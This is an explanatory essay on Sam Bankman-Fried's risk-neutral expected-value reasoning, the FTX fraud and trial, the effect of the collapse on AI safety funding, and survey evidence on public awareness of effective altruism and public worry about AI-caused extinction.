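The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022 for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society, caring only about a gamble's expected value and not how widely its outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

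Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried checked that the two Earths would not interact, since a duplicate is worth less if humanity would have settled that planet anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the game.

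If the present Earth is worth 1, a single round has an expected value of:

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 again, but it also multiplies the chance of having anything left by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Expected value | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12%, or 1 in 840 | 1,024 |
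| 100 | 7.24 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

By the hundredth round, the game resembles Pascal's mugging because nearly all the expected value comes from an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. Another round always raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, and anyone who never stops is certain to lose everything.

Cowen put this to Bankman-Fried by alluding to the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to play. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would simply gamble the world into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried understood the objection and was prepared to accept the odds. He answered that this wouldn't necessarily happen, because he might gamble the world into "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

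### The Kelly rule

The classic answer to the St. Petersburg paradox is that gamblers should maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. *The Kelly Criterion* credits the idea to Bernoulli, and in 1956 John Kelly worked out what it implies for repeated bets. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 is as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. Halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad.

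Suppose a gambler at Cowen's odds can choose what fraction of her wealth, f, to stake in each round. She either gains that fraction or loses it, so the Kelly rule tells her to choose the f that maximises:

0.51 × log(1 + f) + 0.49 × log(1 − f)

For even-money bets like this one, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. After ten rounds her expected wealth grows by only 0.4%, compared with 22% for someone who stakes everything each time. But ten losses in a row would still leave her with 82% of her starting wealth, and over a long enough series of bets she will almost certainly end up richer than people who regularly stake more. Cowen's game doesn't allow small stakes, so she would refuse to play it.

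### Why should altruists gamble more?

Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and thought it too cautious for people who give their money away. A second million dollars does less for a person than the first, which is a good reason not to gamble with money meant for oneself. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to charity. Fighting a single tropical disease can use a billion dollars a year, and he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

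Sam Bankman-Fried said he had founded FTX on the basis of expected-value reasoning. He gave the exchange a 20% chance of success, which made him the most optimistic person in the company. But the leading exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, so even a 20% chance of matching them was worth hundreds of millions a year in expectation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful people, "and maybe least successful."

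The argument is sound for a small donor. If someone who supplies a thousandth of a charity's income goes bankrupt, the charity is hardly affected, so that donor can reasonably take risks that would be foolish with a pension. The argument is much weaker for a donor who supplies a large share of a movement's income. If he loses his money, the movement has to drop projects that may be far better than the extra ones it would have funded if he had won. Returns also diminish at different rates in different fields. There are always more bednets to buy, but in 2022 there were not many experienced AI safety researchers to hire.

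None of this supports playing Cowen's game, because other donors can carry on if one fails, but nobody can carry on after the Earth disappears. Bankman-Fried had seen part of the problem himself. In a Twitter thread about the Kelly rule, he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. Under the rule, he would bet about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000. He said he would not bet all of it, because someone who loses everything can never bet again.

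The most serious omission was the people whose money was at stake. Return to a single bet at 51 to 49, and suppose that losing also harms other people by an amount h, measured as a fraction of the stake. The expected gain is then:

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × (1 + h) = 0.02 − 0.49h

The bet's expected value is negative whenever h is more than about 0.04, so a risk-neutral altruist should refuse it if a loss would do over about 4% more damage than the money is worth to the donor. FTX's customers lost savings that many of them needed, and its grantees lost their funding. A correct expected-value calculation would have included those harms and the damage to every cause associated with Sam Bankman-Fried.

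Bankman-Fried's probability estimates were also poor. He told Wiblin there was less than a 10% chance that he would end up giving away under $1 billion, because "something real bad" would have to happen first. Alameda was already using customers' deposits when he said this.

### The evidence at the trial

Ellison testified against Bankman-Fried in October 2023, under an agreement with prosecutors. She said he was more willing than most people to take risks if he thought they had "positive EV", meaning positive expected value. She remembered him saying he would accept a coin flip that could cost him $10 million, as long as he stood to win more than that (Michigan Public, 2023). He also told her he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, if heads would make it at least twice as good.

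Her most revealing story was about an actual decision. In 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted Alameda to put another $3 billion into start-ups. He gave Ellison a list of things that could go wrong, including a fall in the price of FTT, and asked her to work out the risk. She concluded that if lenders recalled all their loans at once, Alameda would find it "almost impossible" to repay them. She believed it would have to use customers' money, but he made the investments anyway.

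On her second day of testimony, Caroline Ellison described Sam Bankman-Fried as a utilitarian who, unlike some others, thought rules like "don't lie" or "don't steal" did not fit into that framework, according to Fortune (2023). *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023) quotes her as saying that over time this made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal". In June 2022 she prepared seven alternative versions of Alameda's accounts to hide its debts, and Bankman-Fried chose the one to send to lenders, as White recounts in *The FTX trial, day six*. Ellison cried on the stand as she described the relief she felt when FTX collapsed and she no longer had to lie.

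The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. At the sentencing on 28 March 2024, his lawyer, Marc Mukasey, brought expected value back into the case to argue that his client was no ordinary thief. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes Mukasey calling him an "awkward math nerd" who "speaks in expected value calculations", and reports his claim that Bankman-Fried acts out of maths rather than malice. The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this was troubling, because it meant Bankman-Fried would commit the same crimes again if he "thought the mathematics would justify it".

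Judge Lewis Kaplan largely agreed with Roos. *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* (Guzman, 2024), a report from an outlet whose investors included Alameda's venture arm, quotes him at length. Kaplan read out Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral", then said Bankman-Fried had been weighing "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability or improbability", against the gain from getting away with it. "That was the game," he said. "It's his nature." DL News reports that Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried's only regret was having made "a very bad bet about the likelihood that he gets caught".

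Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) adds that Kaplan disapproved of expected value and said it could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis. That comparison misrepresents cost-benefit analysis, in which a government economist counts the costs to everyone a policy affects. In the calculation Kaplan described, the only cost is the offender's own punishment. Economists have modelled burglars and tax cheats this way since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. A person can reason like this without caring about future generations or anyone else.

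Bankman-Fried's lawyers also wanted to tell the jury how well the Anthropic investment had done. Kaplan refused, comparing the argument to robbing the Federal Reserve, spending the money on lottery tickets and happening to win. The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion to help repay customers. By the time of Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, the shares could have been worth around $35 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, found that his claim that he could have repaid everyone did not matter. Expected-value reasoning supports both courts on this point, since the quality of a bet depends on what the gambler knew when he made it.

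### Did expected-value reasoning cause the fraud?

Many observers thought expected-value reasoning contributed to the FTX collapse. Philanthropy Daily called the world-destroying coin flip "exactly the type of utilitarian logic" that had put Bankman-Fried in custody. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, returned to the double-or-nothing exchange in the month of the sentencing. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Bankman-Fried described his approach to risk in the same way to several people, before anyone had a reason to ask about it, and he ran Alameda accordingly. He went ahead after hearing Ellison's warning about the $3 billion, as a risk-neutral gambler might well have done.

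Effective altruists replied that Bankman-Fried had broken rules they had published. Toby Ord had written in *The Precipice* that people who think something immensely important is at stake feel licensed to do whatever it takes, and that "we must never give in to such temptation." MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which appeared three months before the collapse, said that naive calculations that justify harm for the sake of good consequences are "in practice, almost never correct." MacAskill pointed to such passages on 11 November 2022 and wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, "he must have thought he was above such considerations."

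A naive maximiser of expected value assesses each act separately and does whatever seems to have the best consequences. A more careful one recognises that people about to steal for a good cause tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the chance of discovery, and so decides in advance not to steal. This policy has a higher expected value because it avoids acting on mistaken calculations.

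But if the only reason to be honest is that dishonesty usually backfires, someone who is sure that his own case is an exception has no reason left, and Bankman-Fried had unusual confidence in his own judgement. MacAskill also argued that harming people may be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome, and that a person who is unsure about morality should give that possibility some weight. A pure Benthamite gives it none. The published rules therefore had the least force for a self-confident Benthamite, the kind of believer who most needed them.

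Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at Open Philanthropy, the movement's other large funder, had warned about this on 2 September 2022, ten weeks before FTX went bankrupt. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximising anything is dangerous unless you are sure it is the right thing to maximise, and that effective altruists disagree about what that is. He thought the movement's core ideas created a constant temptation to do harm and gave members too little guidance, and that most members resisted because they were sensible and moderate. After the collapse he said he would keep most of the essay, but would be less reassuring about how well the movement was avoiding the danger.

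A less philosophical explanation is that Bankman-Fried was a fraudster with a good story. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* calls him "an amoral capitalist who cloaked himself in a fake humanitarianism." Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried swapped a luxury company car for a cheaper one because it was better for his image, and that he thought his untidy hair had been very valuable. Kaplan said the goal was power and influence. Fortune (2024) puts his political donations at more than $93 million. Days after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in messages whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". Futurism treats his reply as an admission that it was, but the phrase was Piper's, and he agreed with the qualification that this was not all of it.

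When MacAskill returned to the question in the spring of 2024, he had come to doubt that Bankman-Fried made any careful calculation before taking the money. He drew on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed dozens of executives convicted of financial crimes and found that few had weighed the pros and cons. Most had acted on intuition, with little sense of the people they were hurting. MacAskill had an obvious interest in an explanation that cleared the ideas he had taught, but it fits much of what happened in 2022. Many frauds develop through repaying impatient lenders with customers' money and sending out false accounts, including frauds by people who know nothing about utilitarianism.

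Expected-value reasoning probably explains the size of the risks better than it explains the theft. Bankman-Fried's risk-neutrality made it likely that Alameda would eventually face losses it could not cover. A risk-neutral investor who respected other people's property would then have gone bankrupt, and nobody would have gone to prison. Ellison's testimony suggests that his utilitarianism also weakened their commitment to rules that might have stopped them. But that is one co-operating witness's account, and the jury did not have to decide why he did it. Most people who accept expected-value reasoning, including nearly all effective altruists, have never stolen anything.

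The FTX case still supports the distrust psychologists had measured towards people who might break a promise when the calculation favours it. Ellison described Bankman-Fried as thinking this way. A listener who heard him accept Cowen's bet in January 2022 would have had good reason to keep her savings out of FTX, but his answer was not evidence either way about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### The damage to AI safety

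The Future Fund's staff, along with MacAskill, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy. They said the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Some people had left jobs or begun research because of those promises. Fortune (2024) rejected the idea that nobody had really got hurt, and listed non-profits still waiting for promised grants among the victims, alongside FTX's customers and investors.

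Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return payments that a failed company made shortly before it collapsed. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay nearly $27 million. In 2023 FTX's administrators demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

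Open Philanthropy could not simply replace the lost money. It paused most new commitments to longtermist causes while it worked out how much it could afford, then raised its standards for grants. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. The shortage did not last, and by 2025 the organization, renamed Coefficient Giving, was granting more than three times as much a year for long-term and existential risks as the Future Fund had paid out in its first months. Anthropic kept the $500 million because the administrators sold FTX's shares in the company to new investors. One buyer was the Ford Foundation, which also funds work on AI's present harms.

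Researchers worried about their reputations as well as their budgets. In December 2022, The New York Times counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and individual researchers, nearly all of it in Anthropic. People close to these projects told the newspaper that his fall might cast doubt on their work. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had already published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 November, while facts were still emerging. He wrote that he cared about the future of humanity more than anything else, and that fraud for its sake was still unacceptable. A week later, 80,000 Hours put a notice above its interview with Bankman-Fried, saying it no longer endorsed him as an example of a high-impact career.

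Critics of the movement saw the collapse as confirmation of their concerns. Timnit Gebru's article in Wired, published that same month, objected to who had funded the field and what they had wanted from it, and the collapse made both objections much harder to dismiss. The wider public was less interested, and later surveys found that most people had never heard of effective altruism.

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, who had built their reputations without Bankman-Fried or his money.

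## How much does the public know or care about effective altruism and FTX?

Very few Americans know what effective altruism is, and the collapse of FTX did little to change that. Some polls have put awareness much higher, mainly because people tend to say they have heard of things they haven't. The collapse mattered far more inside the movement, where many members lost trust in their leaders.

### Why do so many people say yes?

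*Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?* (Moss, 2023) disputed a finding by the polling company YouGov that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Moss's employer, the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had surveyed 6,130 American adults in the spring of 2022, and 19% said they had heard of effective altruism. But the survey also asked people to explain the term, and on its strictest test, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2.6% of the population knew what it meant. Moss thought even that was probably a little high.

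YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* asked "Are you familiar with effective altruism?", and 28% answered yes, 52% answered no and 20% were not sure. The question can't separate people who know the term from people who mistakenly think they do. According to Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, most people who wrongly claim to know a term aren't lying. They don't want to seem ignorant, and they give themselves the benefit of the doubt when a phrase sounds familiar. "Effective" and "altruism" are both ordinary words, so people can easily guess roughly what the phrase means. Moss adds that some people seem to confuse the term with ideas from biology such as reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others that are likely to return the favour.

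To measure how often respondents wrongly say they have heard of a term, Rethink Priorities included a phrase its staff had invented, "globally neutral advocacy", in the list. In October 2023, more than 12% of respondents said they had heard of it, compared with 16% for effective altruism. In 2025 the figures were 8% and 12%, again a gap of only about four percentage points.

The 2025 figures come from Pulse, a survey of American attitudes to charity that Rethink Priorities has run twice. Respondents first see a list of terms and pick the ones they have heard of. Those who pick effective altruism then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it in their own words. Rethink's staff grade the explanations by two standards and don't count definitions copied from the internet. A vague answer that touches on some of the movement's ideas meets the permissive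 standard. The stringent standard requires an unmistakable reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or careers, or to someone associated with the movement.

The table shows what this method and its earlier versions have found among American adults.

| Survey | Respondents | Said they had heard of effective altruism | Met the permissive standard | Met the stringent standard |
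|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

In 2025, at most about one in six people who claimed to know the term could show that they did. The apparent decline since 2022 may not be real, because Rethink Priorities tightened its checks over time, partly to catch people who looked up the answer. The 2023 sample was also small, and only some of its members answered this version of the question. Still, the table shows no jump in awareness between the first and second surveys, even though FTX collapsed between them.

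The stringent standard probably misses some people, since someone who once read an article about effective altruism may remember little beyond the name or may not bother to type out an explanation. In October 2023, Rethink Priorities showed a separate group the term with its definition, and 5% said they had already known both the term and the ideas. The survey didn't test their understanding, so that figure is probably too high. The share of American adults who knew what effective altruism was is probably between 1% and 5%, and likely nearer 1%.

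Nearly all the careful evidence on this subject comes from Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to the movement it measures. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* describes AI surveys it conducted with support from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and models of the movement's growth that the Centre for Effective Altruism now uses. Rethink Priorities replaced a 22% estimate of awareness of effective altruism with one close to zero, even though its ties might have tempted it to make the movement look popular. Those ties are more of a concern where the result depends on how it describes the movement to people who have never heard of it.

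### Better known than the philosophers

In the second wave of Pulse, which Rethink Priorities ran in early 2025, 5% of respondents said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than said they had heard of globally neutral advocacy. Recognition of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom was around 1 to 2%, no higher than for a made-up person. Six percent had heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, compared with 63% for Doctors Without Borders and 62% for OpenAI.

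Far more people had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried (20%) than of any of the philosophers, and 16% had heard of FTX. These figures had fallen by two and three points respectively since the previous summer. Rethink Priorities didn't ask people to explain who Bankman-Fried was, so some of the 20% were presumably bluffing too. Even so, at least ten times as many people recognised his name as could give a clear account of effective altruism. Most Americans who remember the scandal must therefore remember it as a story about cryptocurrency or fraud, and can't hold it against effective altruism because they don't know he was an effective altruist.

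Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what effective altruism was, and it was better known among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and graduates, especially those from a few top-ranked universities. Many journalists, congressional staff and technology executives fit that description. Familiarity could therefore be much higher than the national average of 1% among people who write about AI policy or make it, and a national survey can't show what they think. After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by it, which is plausible but hearsay.

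### Did FTX make people dislike effective altruism?

Of the few people who had really heard of effective altruism in early 2025, 65 to 70% viewed it positively and 20 to 28% negatively, depending on how strictly awareness was judged. Those who had also heard of FTX were less favourable. Their average rating of the movement was 4.4 under the stringent standard and 4.5 under the permissive one, compared with 5.6 and 5.5 among those who had not heard of FTX. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large (p = 0.008 and p = 0.01), but the groups were small, because only about 55 to 110 of the 5,600 people surveyed (one to two per cent) counted as having heard of effective altruism.

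The gap in opinion between people who have heard of FTX and people who haven't doesn't show that FTX turned people against effective altruism. People who have heard of FTX probably follow business and technology news more closely, so they are more likely to have read other criticism of the movement, such as Émile Torres's essays or complaints about its influence on AI companies. They might have disliked it even if FTX had never existed. People who already disliked effective altruism may also have paid more attention when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent supporters, went on trial, and so been more likely to remember the name of his company.

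The grading adds to the problem, because a respondent can meet the stringent standard by naming a figure associated with the movement, as in "the thing Sam Bankman-Fried believed in." The survey therefore counts some people who know of effective altruism only because of the fraud as informed critics, though most of them would have counted as unaware before November 2022. FTX could thus lower the movement's average rating even if nobody who had liked effective altruism changed their mind.

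Some more direct evidence suggests that the scandal matters. In the first wave of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. But nine people out of 4,890 are too few to estimate how much damage the scandal did. To measure that, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they learned about FTX, or remind a randomly chosen half of a sample about it and compare the two halves.

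### Before and after the collapse

Public surveys from before and after FTX collapsed in November 2022 gave similar results. Rethink Priorities found that attitudes among Americans who knew of effective altruism were still positive after the collapse, and may have improved slightly. About 99% of these Americans didn't mention FTX.

University students, whom the movement had worked hard to recruit, hardly mentioned FTX either. A survey commissioned by Rethink Priorities and conducted between November 2022 and February 2023 found 233 students who had come across effective altruism. When asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX,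 and both said they hadn't noticed any effect.

These results are only somewhat reassuring for the movement. A student who thinks less of effective altruism because of FTX may still define it without mentioning the company. The students also answered months before Bankman-Fried's trial put him back on front pages.

Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 1,312 of them about the crisis. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. This drop is more significant than it looks because unhappy members tend to leave, so the ratings of those who stay usually cluster near the top. Of the 951 respondents who rated both dates, 43% gave a lower score for December and only 4% a higher one. Memory could have exaggerated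 the drop, but the movement's annual survey, which opened before the collapse, also found lower satisfaction among people who answered after it, at every level of involvement.

More members had concerns about the movement's leaders and organisations than about its ideas. A quarter said the crisis had given them concerns about the principles or philosophy of effective altruism, and 66% said it had not. But 48% had concerns about the leaders of its main organisations, and 58% about the organisations themselves. Nearly a third (31%) had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, not counting anyone who had worked at FTX or Alameda, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Most members saw the fraud as a failure of judgement by people they had trusted, whereas many critics saw it as the natural result of expected-value reasoning.

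The most committed members were the least worried about the philosophy and the most worried about the organisations and their leaders. People who prioritised longtermist causes had fewer concerns of every kind than those who cared more about global poverty, even though longtermist projects had lost the most money.

The true reaction may have been worse than these figures suggest, since anyone who had left in disgust was less likely to fill in the questionnaire. It could also have been milder, if angry members were more likely to respond. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a conflict of interest, because it helped run a survey that measured trust in the Centre itself. Even so, members trusted it less than they trusted Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours, though most did trust it.

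It isn't possible to say exactly how much further trust fell inside the movement than outside it, because nobody asked the public the same questions. Asking the public about trust in effective altruism's leaders would have been difficult, since hardly any Americans could have named one.

### Do people like the ideas?

People who have never heard of effective altruism tend to approve of it once they learn what it is. At the end of the Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities gave them a short description. The description said that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, offered the example of comparing how much charities achieve per dollar, and listed AI as one of several causes. In early 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively.

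YouGov found even more support. Among those who claimed to have heard of effective altruism, 81% approved of it. YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* defined it as an attempt to do as much good as one's resources allow, guided by evidence and reason. *YouGov Poll on SBF and EA*, a forum post, describes the result as a pleasant surprise, since respondents might have had Bankman-Fried in mind and given hostile answers. But that definition is hard to disapprove of, because few people would say they prefer to do less good or to ignore the evidence. Neither description mentions 10¹⁶ future lives or a choice between a grandson and a stranger.

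Answers to more specific questions were less encouraging for the movement. People seem to like the idea of effective giving more than its usual conclusions. In the 2024 wave of Pulse, most Americans rejected the view that, because Americans are rich by world standards, it would be both possible and morally good for most of them to give 10% of their income to people in poor countries. Rethink Priorities estimated that 69% would support donating to cancer research more than donating to global health and poverty, the cause on which the movement built its reputation. Only 2% of donors had used a recognised charity evaluator.

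Approval of the description also fell a little between the two waves, from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans. Republicans therefore approved less of the movement's ideas, and their approval was falling faster, well over a year before officials in a Republican administration began to attack the movement by name.

The best evidence on longtermism itself is a small pilot study described in Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*. The respondents were probably British, since the questionnaire recorded British school qualifications. They read two arguments and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. One was that humanity could survive for millions of years, so most people who will ever live may live in the distant future, and that influencing how well that future goes is "much more important than anything else". The other was that we have a special obligation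 to people who are alive and in need today, and that it would be "heartless" to neglect them for people who don't yet exist.

On average, respondents agreed with the second argument, while their answers to the first centred on the midpoint of the scale. The first argument is a version of strong longtermism, which MacAskill expected to meet a lot of pushback, but these respondents did not push back much. Rethink Priorities suspects that they weren't sure what to make of it, which seems likely, because anyone who fully accepted the second argument ought to have rejected the first. The wording may also have mattered, since one argument mentions terrible pain and injustice while the other is about numbers of people.

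The pilot also separated two reasons for resisting longtermism. Some people think those alive now matter more than those who might live later. Others doubt that anyone can do much about the distant future, and agree, for example, that money spent on shaping events thousands of years from now would be wasted. Both attitudes predicted a preference for spending on present needs over reducing threats to humanity or improving the far future. Evidence about what works could in principle answer the practical doubt, which is much like the doubt about whether a single donation can change the odds of a catastrophe, but it would not change the moral view that people alive now matter more.

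Younger respondents were the most favourable to the longtermist argument, and men rated it more highly than women. But the pilot had so few respondents that most differences between groups are too uncertain to rely on. Its arguments also contained no probabilities or expected-value calculations, so the answers can't show whether ordinary people object to multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number of lives.

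### Since the attacks of September 2026

When the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026, Scribner (2026) introduced the movement to Axios readers as something they were unlikely to know, in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. That was a reasonable assumption, given the evidence from Pulse.

Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, responded to the attacks the following month in his newsletter. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he wrote that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, and contrasted this with the president's low approval ratings. He cited an article in The Economist from 1 October but gave no percentage and didn't explain what counted as familiarity.

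Polls have defined familiarity with effective altruism in several ways, and approval varies with the definition. YouGov found 81% approval among people who merely claimed to know the term. Rethink Priorities found 65 to 70% among those who could explain it and 57% among those who had just read a friendly description. All of these are majorities, but they predate the attacks. Singer's claim is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that effective altruism has kept its support since then. The comparison with the president is also unfair, because nearly every American has an opinion of him, while the movement's majority may be a majority of 1 or 2% of the population.

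The second wave of Pulse, published before the attacks began, still seems to be the latest measure of public awareness of effective altruism. Awareness may not have soared since then, given that months of FTX headlines and a criminal trial left it about where it was. But people could follow the FTX story as a case of stolen deposits without learning what effective altruism was, whereas anyone who follows a campaign against effective altruists is likely to learn at least the name.

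## How worried is the public about AI catastrophe, and which arguments move people?

Most Americans think AI might destroy humanity, although only about one in a hundred can explain what effective altruism is. Public First, a London company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

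The timing may have raised these figures. Days earlier, a researcher had left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. But other polls that month also found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 35% somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

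In Britain, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten percentage points in 2023, after six years of tracking by YouGov (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*, 2023). An international Gallup study found more fear for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

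Americans who use AI are more optimistic about it than those who don't. YouGov (2025) found that 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Either using AI reassures people or worried people avoid it. In both cases, Gallup's pattern is probably due more to other differences between rich and poor countries than to AI use.

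### The trend since 2023

Pollsters word their questions differently, so we can't tell from most of these figures whether worry has grown. But since April 2023, YouGov has used the same wording to ask how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines results from YouGov (2023), YouGov's November 2023 poll and the 2025 article with a late-2024 figure that MarketingProfs reported.

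| Date | American adults surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The June 2025 poll has a margin of error of about four points, so its result is barely distinguishable from the first one. The dip in between is large enough to be real. Concern started high, in the weeks after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and fell as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off. The series can't show how the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, affected public concern, because the polling began afterward. But nearly half of Americans were worried about extinction less than five months after FTX went bankrupt.

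YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism had only just begun by then, so they can't explain much of a gap that opened over three years. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. It was larger when YouGov asked a few days later how serious the risks of AI were, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Although these polls group people differently, they suggest that Republicans are nearly as likely as Democrats to see a danger but much less likely to be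 alarmed by it.

Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that sentiment against AI seems to have grown since the attacks started, and cites Politico's 63%. But a single poll can't show growth, and Public First finished its interviews on 15 September, when the campaign had only just begun.

### How the question changes the answer

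In July 2023, between its readings of 46% and 43%, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. It found that 76% agreed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. People can agree with that even if they think the threat is unlikely. In a 2026 poll for The Argument, an American magazine, only 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

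"Concern" is ambiguous too. Someone may say she is very concerned because she thinks extinction is probable, or because it would be so terrible that even a remote possibility disturbs her. "Moderate risk" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. So Politico's 63% can't be converted into a public p(doom). Asking for numbers wouldn't solve the problem either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates depend heavily on the question's format.

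Some of the worry may not be specifically about AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned. In the same survey, 84% worried about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on personal privacy. In April 2023, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of human extinction that concerned more Americans than AI did.

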